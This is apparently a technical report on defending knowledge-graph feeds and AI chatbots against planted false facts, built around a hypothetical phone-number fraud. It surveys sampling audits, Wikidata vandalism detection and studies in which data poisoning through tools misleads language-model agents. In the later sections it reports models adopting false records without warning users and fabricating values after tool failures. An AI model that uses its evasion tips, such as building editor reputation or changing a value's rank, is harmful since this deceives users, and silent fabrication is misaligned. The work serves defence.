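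If the graph contains the same false fact as the model, the screen will let the false answer through. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on medical graphs, one false abstract was enough to add a false link. An attacker could corrupt both the model and the graph with the same article if one company collects it as training text and another extracts triples from it. The two would then agree because they share a source. The screen may also cast doubt on a correct answer if the graph lacks a recent discovery.

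A checker's scoring method can make a planted triple especially effective. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker called FAITH, which splits a medical answer into separate claims and finds the shortest chain of links between the two entities in each claim. It scores the claim by how closely the relations in the chain match the claimed one and how specific the intermediate entities are. A planted triple that repeats the false claim creates a one-link chain with a perfectly matching relation and no intermediate entity to lower the score.

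FAITH came closer to doctors' judgments than the other automatic methods that Zhou and colleagues tested. They used a large medical graph that draws on more than 200 specialist vocabularies, and they acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the graph's quality. If the things a claim mentions can't be found in the graph, FAITH marks the claim as unverifiable. This is a sensible way to handle gaps, but it doesn't protect against a false triple about a well-known drug.

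Shami and colleagues point out that methods relying entirely on a graph can't assess that graph's accuracy. A supplier that doubts its medical graph should therefore compare the disputed triple with a graph built from different sources, or with a copy saved before the suspicious article appeared. The older copy will lack genuine discoveries made since then, so a mismatch doesn't prove poisoning, but it is a reason for a person to open the article behind the triple and look for a second study by other researchers.

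## Auditing a whole feed by sampling and by reviewing changes

Checking a triple against its source article takes a few minutes, and a feed may contain millions of triples. Suppose the retailer's feed covers 40,000 companies with 25 triples each, or one million in all, and the supplier sends an update every week. At three minutes per triple, one person would need about 28 working years to check the first delivery. The retailer can instead check a random sample to estimate the feed's overall accuracy, but to find one planted phone number, it has to select triples another way.

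### How many facts to check

A feed's accuracy is the share of its triples that are correct. The auditor draws triples at random, scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and takes the average. If the true accuracy is p, a single score has a variance of p × (1 − p), and the average of n scores has a variance of p × (1 − p) ÷ n. The square root of that variance is the standard error. In about 95% of samples, the average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. Setting this distance equal to the margin of error e and solving for n gives the sample size:

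`n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²`

For an accuracy of around 90% and a margin of three points either way, this is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or 385 triples after rounding up. An auditor who doesn't know the accuracy should assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, 1,068 triples. Halving the margin quadruples the number of checks.

The size of the feed doesn't appear in the formula, so 385 checks would be enough for a graph like Diffbot's as well as for the retailer's. The sample has to be random, which rules out demonstration records chosen by the supplier. An overall figure of 90% can hide a much worse field. If the retailer cares about phone numbers, it needs a separate sample of phone numbers.

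### Checking several facts about the same company

A random sample of 385 triples would cover almost 385 different companies, and the checker would have to work out which real company each record means. Checking several facts about one company is quicker, because the checker identifies it once and can often find all the facts on the same page. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) measured the difference on a graph of film facts. Checking 174 triples about 174 entities took 3.53 hours, while 178 triples about 24 entities took 1.4 hours. Both samples had a margin of error of just under five points. From these and similar tasks, the researchers estimated that a person needs 45 seconds to identify an entity and another 25 seconds to check each fact.

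The method, two-stage cluster sampling, first draws companies with a probability proportional to their number of triples, then picks a few triples at random from each company drawn. If IBM has 200 triples and Tarnbeck has 10, the auditor is 20 times as likely to draw IBM, but once both are drawn, each IBM triple is a twentieth as likely to be picked as each Tarnbeck triple. Every triple therefore has the same overall chance of being checked, and the average accuracy of the companies drawn is a fair estimate for the feed. Giving every company the same chance and checking all its triples works much worse. On a small graph of sports facts, that approach would have taken about eight hours instead of two.

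The saving has a cost, because facts about one company tend to be right or wrong together, for example when the software has linked a page to the wrong record. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

`design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r`

Here m is the number of triples per company, and r measures how alike they are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all correct or all wrong). With four triples per company and an r of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, so the auditor needs about 500 checks instead of 385. At the speeds above, 500 checks on 125 companies take about 5 hours, compared with 7.5 hours for 385 checks on 385 companies. If r were above about 0.3, this method would save no time. Gao and colleagues found that three to five triples per entity usually worked best. The saving was 60% in the film test but close to zero on a graph that was 99% accurate, where about 30 checks were enough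 with either method.

An auditor can also use these designs to measure a single step of the process, as *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) does for entity linking.

When an update arrives, the auditor can keep the old results, check a sample of the new triples, and combine the two estimates, weighted by number of triples. If 900,000 old triples are 92% accurate and 100,000 new ones are 60% accurate, the whole feed is 88.8% accurate. This saves a lot of labour, but an unrepresentative first sample distorts every later estimate. Gao and colleagues considered only updates that add triples. If an update replaces Tarnbeck's phone number, the auditor has to discard any earlier check of that number.

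Language models can reduce the work further if people still judge the facts. Marchesin and colleagues found that accuracy estimates taken directly from models were off by up to 45%. They got better results by having several models vote on each triple and using the votes only to sort entities into groups with similar scores. People then checked a sample from each group, which cut the work of human checking by 11% to 54%. Bad votes make the groups less useful but don't bias the estimate, because it uses only the human judgments and weights each group by its size.

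### When nearly every fact is correct

The usual margin of error is unreliable for very accurate feeds. If an auditor checks 30 triples and finds no mistakes, p is 1 and the margin is zero, as if the auditor had proved the whole feed perfect. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, simulated 1,000 audits of each of several graphs to see how often the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy. It did so in 82% of audits for a graph that was 91% accurate, but in only 20% for one that was 99% accurate.

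The stopping rule causes part of the trouble, because an auditor who stops as soon as the margin of error is small enough will stop too early after a lucky run of correct triples. In a later set of simulations, 7% of the audits of the 91%-accurate graph ended after 30 triples, all of them correct.

Marchesin and Silvello recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the sample. With z equal to 1.96 and p now standing for the accuracy in the sample, its two ends are:

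`(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)`

When all n sampled triples are correct, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n ÷ (n + 3.84), so 30 correct triples out of 30 give an interval from 88.7% to 100%. For 53 out of 55, the usual interval runs from 91.6% to an impossible 101.2%, and the Wilson interval runs from 87.7% to 99.0%. For a cluster sample, the auditor also has to allow for the design effect, because otherwise the interval may be far too narrow when errors are concentrated in certain entities.

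Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, go further and use a credible interval. The auditor starts with an assumption about how likely each level of accuracy is, then updates it with the results of the checks. Given that assumption, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies in the final interval. People often read ordinary confidence intervals this way too, but wrongly, because the 95% there describes how often the method succeeds over many audits. If the auditor treats every accuracy as equally likely at the start and then finds no errors in n checks, the lower end is:

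`0.05^(1 ÷ (n + 1))`

This is 90.8% for 30 checks and 99.2% for 385. The table shows how many triples an auditor using simple random samples would have to check on average for a margin of five points.

| True accuracy | Wilson interval | Credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 41 | 32 |
| 91% | 114 | 96 |
| 85% | 190 | 182 |
| 54% | 378 | 378 |

A five-point margin is of little use to a buyer who has paid for 99% accuracy and might be getting 95%, even though the small numbers in the first row are tempting.

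An auditor who already knows how accurate similar graphs are can build that into the starting assumption. In one example, knowing that two comparable graphs were 80% and 90% accurate reduced the average number of checks from 222 to 63. But each of those assumptions counted as much as 100 checks, none of which had been made on the graph being audited. If a retailer used the supplier's advertised accuracy as its starting assumption, the audit result would partly reflect the supplier's claim.

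### Why a random sample misses planted facts

Even a perfect score does not rule out tampering. If all 385 sampled triples are correct, the credible interval still includes error rates of up to almost 0.8%, or about 7,700 wrong triples in the retailer's feed.

A fraudster needs far fewer. Take a feed of 42 million items, the size of a graph in one experiment on planted facts, and suppose that three of them are false. A random sample of 385 has about a 0.003% chance of including any of the three, or roughly one in 36,000. The chance of missing all three depends on the share of the feed that the auditor checks:

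`chance of missing all three = (1 − share checked)³`

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three false items, the auditor must reduce the chance of missing all three to 0.05. The cube root of 0.05 is about 0.368, so the auditor can leave 36.8% of the feed unchecked and must check the other 63.2%, or about 26.5 million items. At 25 seconds each, that would take one person about a century. The calculation assumes that the checker recognizes every false item, which is optimistic.

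Random sampling is still good for finding widespread faults. If a broken extractor had spoiled 1% of the triples, a sample of 385 would include at least one spoiled triple 98% of the time. The retailer can therefore use an accuracy audit to check whether the supplier's software works, but not whether somebody has changed Tarnbeck's number.

### Checking where tampering is most likely

The retailer has a better chance if it spends its checks where a false fact would be valuable to someone and easy to plant. Four signs are useful:

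- The fact is in a field that can cost people money or harm them, such as a phone number, a payment address or a drug dose.
- Only one source gives it, or several sources that probably copied one another.
- It is new or has recently changed.
- It comes from a source that outsiders can edit or take over, such as a neglected directory or a site that accepts uploads.

Drainlist's false number illustrates all four. Suppose that 60,000 of the retailer's million triples are contact details, that 300 of those change in a typical week, and that 25 of the new values have only one source. The table shows how likely the retailer, with time for 60 checks, is to check Tarnbeck's number.

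| Where the retailer looks | Triples there | Chance of checking Tarnbeck's number |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed | 1,000,000 | 0.006% |
| Contact details | 60,000 | 0.1% |
| Contact details that changed this week | 300 | 20% |
| Changed contact details with one source | 25 | 100%, with 35 checks to spare |

The retailer can use the last row only if it knows each fact's sources, which many feeds don't include. Without them, it would have to check all 300 changes, which would take about 15 hours a week at three minutes each.

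The retailer should keep these results separate from its accuracy estimate. A group picked for being suspicious will have a higher error rate than the whole feed, so using that rate would make the supplier look worse than it is. The retailer should also check some facts that show none of the four signs, because an attacker who learns the rules will try to plant facts that don't trigger them.

### Comparing each delivery with the last

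To find recent changes, the retailer compares each delivery with the previous one and lists the triples that have appeared, disappeared or changed value. Wen and colleagues found that an attack can replace most of a graph's relations while barely changing their number, so comparing totals isn't enough. Comparing the triples also reveals deleted facts, which an accuracy audit can't detect because it samples only what the feed still contains.

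The comparison relies on company identifiers staying the same between deliveries. If the supplier merges two records or renumbers them in a rebuild, thousands of unchanged facts will look new. The supplier should send a list of merged and renumbered records with each delivery so the retailer can set those aside before comparing.

Counting changes by field and by source helps the retailer spot problems. If 300 contact details change in a normal week and 3,000 change this week, an extractor has probably broken, and the retailer should hold the whole delivery until the supplier explains the increase. If one small directory accounts for 40 of the 300 changes in a normal week, somebody should check that directory.

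Software can also test whether a delivery obeys fixed rules. The W3C's standard language for such rules is SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, published in 2017. According to *A Review of SHACL* (2021), many mainstream RDF databases include software that checks them. This rule allows each company at most one customer-service number, made up of digits and spaces and starting with a zero:

```
ex:CompanyShape a sh:NodeShape ;
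  sh:targetClass ex:Company ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:customerServiceNumber ;
    sh:maxCount 1 ;
    sh:pattern "^0[0-9 ]+$" ] .
```

A delivery would break this rule if an attack added Drainlist's number beside the true one, but it would pass if the false number replaced the true one, as happened in April. A rule requiring two sources for each phone number would have caught the April change if the feed had included sources. Some tools save time by writing SHACL rules automatically from existing data, but rules derived from a faulty feed may allow the same faults.

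A rule like this one checks a single version of the graph, so it can't detect that one valid number has replaced another. *SHACL Validation under Graph Updates (Extended Paper)* (2025) covers validating graphs as they change, but a graph can pass validation after every update and still contain false facts. The retailer therefore needs to compare versions as well as apply the rules.

### Test records and held changes

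The retailer can use test records to check whether its review works. One kind is a reference set, a list of companies whose phone numbers the retailer has confirmed with them. If one of those numbers changes in the feed without an announcement from the company, the retailer knows something has gone wrong without having to investigate which number is right.

An auditor can also test the reviewers by adding altered phone numbers to their queue, using a private copy of the data, and removing them afterwards. If the reviewers catch 16 out of 20, they catch about 80% of such errors, though with so few tests the Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%. If the same reviewers found eight real false numbers in the changes they examined, there were probably about ten, and they missed about two. Real attacks may be harder to spot than the test errors, in which case the reviewers missed more.

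Finding a suspicious change doesn't help if the chatbot is already giving out the new number. The retailer can keep using the old contact details until someone has confirmed the new ones on the company's own site or with the company. Releasing new details automatically after a few days would be simpler, but an attacker would only have to wait. Until a change is confirmed, the chatbot could send customers to the company's website instead of giving them the old number, which may be out of date.

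### How software reviews changes to Wikidata

Wikidata is the best-documented example of large-scale change review. About ten edits arrive every second, far too many for volunteers to read, so software scores them and people review the ones that seem worst. In 2017 a vandal changed Bulgaria's national anthem on Wikidata to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhones gave that answer to anyone who asked.

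*Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2016) describes a detection program built using 24 million edits that people made between 2012 and 2014. The program looks at 47 features of an edit, including offensive words, strange capitalization, and the editor's country and experience. The researchers counted an edit as vandalism if somebody had reversed it with Wikidata's rollback tool, which was true of 0.4% of the edits. In the test, the program caught 98.8% of the vandalism and wrongly flagged 9% of the good edits.

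Most of the edits the program flags are good, because vandalism is so rare. In a million edits with 4,000 cases of vandalism, the program would catch about 3,950 and also flag almost 90,000 good edits, so only one flagged edit in 24 would be vandalism. Volunteers would still need to read only about a tenth of all edits. With a stricter setting, the program could reverse up to 30% of the vandalism without human review.

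The 98.8% covers only vandalism that somebody had noticed. When the researchers examined a sample of the other edits by hand, about 1% turned out to be vandalism too. One percent of 23.9 million is 239,000 edits, more than twice as many as people had rolled back. This total is rough because the 1% is rounded, but it suggests that most vandalism in those years may have escaped the rollback tool.

The program was also weaker on the part of each Wikidata entry that contains the triples, which is the part that matters most to a feed. Its combined score for catching vandalism and avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.216 there, compared with 0.575 for labels and descriptions. Vandalism is rarer in the part with the triples, which explains some of the gap. The researchers also found that vandals who changed this part often added plausible but false claims, and suggested checking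 them against outside databases and web searches.

In a 2017 competition, programs had to judge Wikidata edits almost as soon as they arrived. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, 2017) reports that the best of five entries would rank a random case of vandalism above a random good edit 94.7% of the time. The 2016 program had managed 99.1%, but it could wait until an editor had finished a series of changes.

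*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer model called Graph2Text. It turns each change into text, writing a changed triple as a short phrase, and a language model trained in about 100 languages scores that text. A final program combines the score with details such as the age of the editor's account. The team compared Graph2Text with ORES, the system Wikidata was using at the time, on edits from summer 2023.

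| Model | Vandalism caught | Edits that people have to review |
|---|---|---|
| Heindorf and colleagues' program, on edits from 2014 | 98.8% | Under 10% |
| ORES, on edits from 2023 | 99% | 55% |
| Graph2Text, on edits from 2023 | 99% | 29% |

The older program's figure doesn't show that it was better, because more than a third of the edits in the 2012–2014 collection came from semi-automatic editing tools and were hardly ever vandalism, which made them easy to dismiss. The 2025 study also counted other kinds of reversal as vandalism. The new model, Graph2Text, can be compared fairly with ORES, and it cuts the reading almost in half. It also did better than ORES on 755 edits that an experienced editor had judged independently.

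False alarms are especially harmful on an openly edited site because newcomers whose edits are reversed are more likely to leave. Graph2Text flagged edits by anonymous users 4.4 times as often as edits by registered users, compared with 5.7 times for ORES. Anonymous users do vandalize more, so some difference is justified. A version without information about the editor lowered the ratio to 2.1, but Trokhymovych and colleagues chose the full model as a compromise between fairness and accuracy. They leave the final decision on each edit to people and say the model would need testing with editors and a community discussion before Wikidata adopted it.

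### What a patient attacker can get past

These programs learn partly from who made an edit. In the 2012–2014 collection, 12.4% of edits by unregistered users were vandalism, but only 0.07% of edits by registered users. An attacker can therefore register, make useful edits for several months, and then change one phone number. Graph2Text gives more weight to the content of a change than ORES does, but the digits 0808 157 0977 don't look false.

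Graph2Text also doesn't cover every kind of change. It skips qualifiers, which add details such as dates to a statement, and ranks, which mark one value as preferred over another. Ranks determine which values go into a "truthy" copy of Wikidata. If an entry already contains both a true and a false number, an attacker could put the false one into the copy just by changing its rank. Non-English text is another weak point, since vandalism there stays on Wikidata more than twice as long as in English text. The model's code and data are public, so an attacker can test an edit privately before making it. The team accepted that risk so that other people could examine and improve the model.

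The retailer's own review has similar gaps. A false number that was already in the first delivery will never show up as a change. An attacker who controls two directories can satisfy a rule that requires two sources, and one who plants a few numbers a month will not trigger an alarm for unusual volume. Each of these methods takes more time or money than Drainlist did. That may be enough to send a phone fraudster elsewhere, but it would not stop someone with a strong reason to target one company.

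A comparison against Tarnbeck's own website is much harder for an attacker to defeat, because patience alone doesn't give anyone control of that site. The retailer should therefore have software compare every contact detail in the first delivery with the relevant company's site, where the software can read it, and periodically repeat the check for details that haven't changed.

### An audit plan for the retailer's feed

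Before it relies on the feed, the retailer carries out three checks.

1. To estimate overall accuracy, it draws companies in batches of 25 and checks four triples for each. It stops when the 95% interval, corrected for the design effect, extends no more than three points either side of its centre, but not before 200 checks and in any case at 1,000. For an accuracy near 90%, this should take about 500 checks. If the whole interval lies below the accuracy that the supplier promised, the retailer rejects the feed.
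2. It checks 473 contact details drawn at random and accepts them if no more than one is wrong. A feed with 1% of its contact details wrong would pass this test only 5% of the time, while a feed with 0.1% wrong would pass 92% of the time.
3. It confirms the phone numbers of the 50 companies that customers ask about most, which become the reference set.

The retailer has to choose the number 473 in advance, because if it adds checks whenever the result is disappointing and stops when the result improves, it will accept bad feeds too often. The three checks take about 31 hours in all, most of it spent on the contact details.

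Software then compares each week's delivery with the previous one and checks it against the SHACL rules. The retailer keeps using the previous delivery if a number in the reference set has changed unexpectedly, or if more than 600 contact details (twice the usual number) have changed. Otherwise, people make 100 checks.

| Group | Triples | Checks a week | When to check more |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or changed contact details with one source or a weakly guarded source | 25 | All 25, before release | After one planted value, check everything from that source |
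| Other new or changed contact details | 275 | 25 at random, before release | After one planted value, hold and check all 275 |
| Unchanged contact details | 59,700 | 10 at random | After one planted value, check everything from that source |
| All other facts | 940,000 | 40, from 10 companies | If accuracy over ten weeks falls by more than three points, repeat the first audit |

Checking the 60 contact details takes three hours, and checking the other 40 facts takes less than half an hour. Checking the five altered numbers added to the queue each week takes another 15 minutes. After four weeks, the retailer has the 20 tests it needs to estimate roughly how many errors its reviewers miss.

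Suppose the supplier's delivery of 7 April contains Drainlist's number for Tarnbeck. The number has the right format, and Tarnbeck is too small to be in the reference set. But the number is a changed phone number with only one source, so it goes into the first group, and the chatbot continues to give out the old number, 0808 157 0142. A reviewer opens Tarnbeck's contact page, finds the old number still there and rejects the new one, two weeks before Tarnbeck would have complained. The reviewer then checks everything else that came from Drainlist.

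If the fraudster had controlled two directories that looked well kept, the number would have gone into the second group, where its chance of being checked would have been 25 in 275, or about 9%. Once released, it would have had only about a 1% chance of being picked for a random check over the following year. The retailer could fix most of this weakness by having software compare all 300 new contact details with the companies' own websites each week and having people review the ones that don't match.

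## Testing how an AI system handles false facts, and limiting the harm

The retailer's audit would have stopped Drainlist's number, but a false number backed by two well-kept sites could still reach the chatbot. The chatbot might then repeat it, warn the customer about it or refuse to give it. The retailer can find out which by putting false facts in a private copy of its database and asking the chatbot the questions that customers ask.

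### A test with planted facts

The retailer already has a reference set of 50 companies whose phone numbers it has confirmed. For each company it prepares four versions of the record and decides in advance how the chatbot should respond to each. *KC-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle conflicting information, also pairs each kind of conflict with an expected safe response.

| What the record contains | What the chatbot should do |
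|---|---|
| The correct number | Give it, without a needless warning |
| A false number | Compare it with the company's website and withhold it |
| Both numbers | Explain that the sources disagree and send the customer to the company's website |
| No number | Admit that it has none |

The version with no number shows whether false data are worse than no data. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents good search results, misleading ones or none, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the right one. GPT-4o averaged 65.8 with good results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones, so misleading results were far worse than none. The 2.8 is close to a worst case, because every search in that test returned misleading material. When only the early results were misleading, a smaller model scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it scored with good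 results throughout.

Some of the planted numbers should look odd and others normal, because models treat them differently. The questions should also vary, so that one customer asks for Tarnbeck's number and another writes that the cellar is flooding and the pump has stopped. With two wordings for each of the 200 records, the test takes 400 conversations.

Someone then sorts the answers by whether the chatbot repeated the false number, repeated it with a warning, gave no number or gave the right one. A language model can do most of the sorting if a person checks a sample. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model and people agreed on whether an answer had adopted a false value in 98.5% of 200 cases. The retailer should also count warnings about correct numbers, since a chatbot that attached a warning to every number would get a perfect score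 on the false ones.

Asking about 50 companies once each is better than asking about one company 50 times, which would show only how consistently the chatbot treats a single fact. Even if the chatbot repeats none of the 50 false numbers, the audit's credible interval for the true repetition rate still extends up to 5.7%.

### The Oracle Poisoning study

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, run in May 2026 on a graph in everyday use that describes software. The graph had about 42 million nodes, such as functions and packages, with links showing which functions call which. Agents queried it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools.

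The attacker in this study could insert false records directly into the database, because the agents' connections shared a login with write access and anyone with a session could use it. A person who edits Drainlist has no such access and has to get a falsehood through extraction, linking and fusion. The study therefore measures what happens once a false record is in the graph, and a buyer can't use it to estimate how often a falsehood from an edited web page gets that far.

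The main scenario was SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Programmers guard against it with a function that cleans the input. The researchers added three linked functions to the graph, including a cleaning function that did not exist in the real software. When asked about this path before the change, an agent found nothing and said it couldn't confirm any protection. After the change, it concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

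The researchers then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly whether the software was protected, 30 times each. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false record in all the other 269. In a second scenario, about a fake version of a software package, they did so in all 270 trials.

These totals are less convincing than they look because they come from repeated questions about two false claims. In the main test, the tool also returned the same false records whatever the model searched for, although a repeat with a live database gave consistent results. The researchers counted six hedged answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as acceptance. Without those, its acceptance rate was 80%, while the other eight models stayed at 100%.

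The results changed a great deal with the wording of the question and the quality of the fake.

| Question and record | Models | False record accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, plausible record | All nine | 100% |
| Open-ended question, plausible record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% |
| The same | GPT-5-mini | 6.9% |
| The same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% |
| Direct question, record with a suspicious name | Three | 0% |
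| Direct question, record with a small flaw, such as a wrong file extension | Three | 15% to 32% |
| Record recommending plainly insecure code | Three | 0% to 20% |

Given the open-ended request to analyse the function's security, the models hedged instead of giving a verdict. That is safer than a wrong "yes", but it doesn't mean they had spotted the fake. The direct question is also closer to what a retailer's customers ask. The results for the crude fakes are little reassurance to Tarnbeck either, because 0808 157 0977 has no suspicious name or wrong file extension to show that it is fake.

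How the data reached the model also mattered. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted the plausible record when the researchers pasted it into the prompt as text, but always accepted it when it came through a tool. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it almost every time either way. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap for arithmetic. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong results from a calculator tool but only 1.8% of the same results when the user supplied them. For web searches, they found hardly any difference. The retailer should therefore test through the connection the real chatbot uses, since pasting records into a chat window could make a vulnerable model look safe.

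### Tests on later models

Newer models still accept plausible falsehoods, though less uniformly than in the Oracle Poisoning study. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 with web search results altered to support a plausible wrong answer. When the false answer reached them, the models adopted it 49% to 59% of the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false answer 33% to 40% of the time. The test's 90 questions are too few to rank the models.

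In the main experiment, with 14 other models, the average was 68.0% for plausible answers and 12.6% for unrelated ones, such as "11" as the name of Germany's chancellor. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false value included a warning to the user. However, one Qwen model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of the cases where it then gave the wrong result of a calculation. An operator who can see the reasoning could use such remarks as an alarm, although they appeared in fewer than 15% of the reasoning summaries from two small GPT models.

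*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports some progress. On its measure of how far false content misleads an agent, an older group of models averaged 58.4% and five newer ones averaged 42.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 26.3%, although in the Oracle Poisoning study it had accepted false records as readily as almost any other model. A good score on one test doesn't reliably predict a good score on another, so the retailer should repeat its own test whenever it changes the model.

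A chatbot's confidence is no substitute for testing how it handles false facts. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one false page at the top of an agent's search results and left the true pages available. Accuracy fell sharply in every leading model tested. The agents didn't search noticeably more than usual, and they remained highly confident in their answers.

### Read-only access and a second source

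The simplest defence in the Oracle Poisoning study is a database login that can read records but not change them. It usually takes one change to the settings, works with any model, causes no false alarms and removes the route that the study's attacker used. The retailer's chatbot has no reason to write to the feed, so it should have a read-only login. But this would not have stopped Drainlist's number, which arrived in the supplier's ordinary delivery.

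A second source can help with that. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models another tool, which searched the software's code and showed that the cleaning function didn't exist. Blind acceptance of the false record fell from 100% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 25% for GPT-5-mini. Most answers pointed out the contradiction or rejected the record. This is encouraging, but the researchers ran only ten trials per model, and GPT-5-mini's 25% is two out of eight.

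The second source also contained an unusually clear answer. In another experiment, the agent could search only the programmers' task records, which didn't mention the cleaning function. It dismissed the omission, saying that not every change gets recorded there, and kept its conclusion. The retailer should therefore check phone numbers somewhere the right one ought to appear, which for Tarnbeck is the company's contact page.

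Looking up the same record twice doesn't count as a second source. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested agents on data-analysis tasks in which a tool returned false results while the underlying tables stayed correct. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent got 89% of the tasks right in one attempt. When only the first result was false, a second attempt raised this to 100%. Telling the agent to verify its first answer did no better than a second attempt, with 90% right, or 97% when it was given a checklist of likely errors.

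The improvement depended on the second result being true. In a smaller set of 24 tasks, agents were right in 95 of 96 attempts when the second result contained true data, and in none of 96 when it was fully corrupted again. A false number stored in the retailer's database will be the same at every lookup, so a second query there would slow the chatbot without correcting the error.

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, reached a similar conclusion with agents that look for security flaws. The agents tended to reject a false claim when they could see from the program's code that it was wrong, but they adopted claims about outside software they could not inspect. Searching several sources helped less when a topic was new and few people had written about it. Few people write about Tarnbeck, which is another reason to go straight to its website.

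### Record histories, warnings and prompted doubt

A record's history can show that the record is new. When agents in the Oracle Poisoning study saw an earlier copy of the graph without the cleaning function, they treated the function as suspicious because it was new. History didn't help when the attacker altered an existing record. Three models saw a function listed as unprotected in January and protected in March, and they accepted the change in 96.6% to 100% of trials. The change looked normal because programmers fix such problems.

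Companies change their phone numbers too, so the history is more useful when a rule holds every new number until someone confirms it than when a chatbot has to guess why a number changed.

Warnings in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, had no measurable effect in the same study. The models acknowledged an instruction to verify everything independently, then accepted the false records anyway. Yang and colleagues got slightly better results by telling six models to make further tool calls when results conflicted. Adoption of false search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and accuracy when the results were correct stayed at 94.2%. An instruction to compare results with the model's own knowledge lowered adoption to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, to 90.9%. Such instructions are easy to add and may be worth including, but the models still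 adopted most of the false results.

Another approach is to question the model after it has answered. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues first used a general prompt, asking whether any of the data could be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised doubts about the false data in every trial, GPT-5-mini in 96.7% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%, but each model raised doubts about genuine data exactly as often.

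This prompt did not help distinguish false records from true ones, but a test on only false records would have made it look excellent.

A more specific prompt, which named the false function and suggested that an attacker might have added it, made the same three models reverse their answers in 96.7% to 100% of trials. But an operator who already knew which record to name would have little need to ask the model. A fair test would also include equally specific prompts about genuine records, since the models might reject those just as often.

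More recent models have a similar problem in code review. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong code it reviewed and rejected 7.8% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of the wrong code but also rejected 58.4% of the correct code, so its verdicts were barely more informative than chance. Checking a phone number against a company's website is easier, and a short program can do most of it without a language model.

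### Showing the source and abstaining

The database can return details about a number along with the number itself. For Drainlist's number, it could give the source, the date, 6 April 2026, and a note that no other site lists the same number. A customer who sees these details has a reason to check Tarnbeck's website before calling. They also help whoever investigates a complaint.

Labels showing a result's source or reliability may have little effect on a model's answers. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, and told six models to take the labels into account. The models adopted 71% to 72% of the false answers whichever source was named, compared with 75.4% without labels. Marking results as unreliable lowered the rate only to 70.3%. Credibility labels worked much better in He's work on building regulations, where they cut one attack's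 success rate by about half. The effect therefore seems to vary a lot between systems. It's safer to have ordinary software, rather than the model, act on the label, for example by withholding any phone number that comes only from sites unconnected to the company.

When the software withholds a number, it should notify the model. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed without reporting an error, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Agents that received an error message reported the failure honestly. The retailer's database should therefore return a message such as "number withheld because sources disagree" instead of an empty field.

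Models can't be relied on to notice conflicts between sources. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes systems that silently choose one side when two documents or two parts of a graph conflict. Even with the paper's own improved method, two models mentioned the conflict in only 38.8% and 30.5% of cases. A fixed rule would be more dependable. Under such a rule, if the phone field contained two numbers, the chatbot would give neither and send the customer to Tarnbeck's website. This would inconvenience some people whenever a company really did change its number, but visiting a website is much less harmful than calling a fraudster.

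### Confirmation before payments and medical use

In November 2026, Luo, Rath and colleagues tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, are more careful when a mistake could hurt someone (*Choosing a Side is not Enough*, 2026). They gave the models documents that contradicted facts the models knew about health, economics and psychology. In a multiple-choice test, only about a third of the answers mentioned the contradiction.

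The researchers then set realistic writing tasks, some low-stakes, such as updating personal notes, and some high-stakes, such as drafting an official leaflet. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were less willing to do the high-stakes tasks, and the models flagged contradictions about as often in both kinds of task. Plausibility made a much bigger difference. The models flagged almost all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are also least likely to catch.

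The operator should decide in advance which actions need confirmation, and have software enforce that requirement regardless of the model's output. Asking the model whether it is sure would not count as confirmation. If an agent is about to pay a supplier whose bank details have changed, the software can stop the payment until an employee has called the supplier on a number recorded before the change. If a medical system suggests a drug because of a link in a graph, a clinician should check the evidence for that link before anyone acts on the suggestion.

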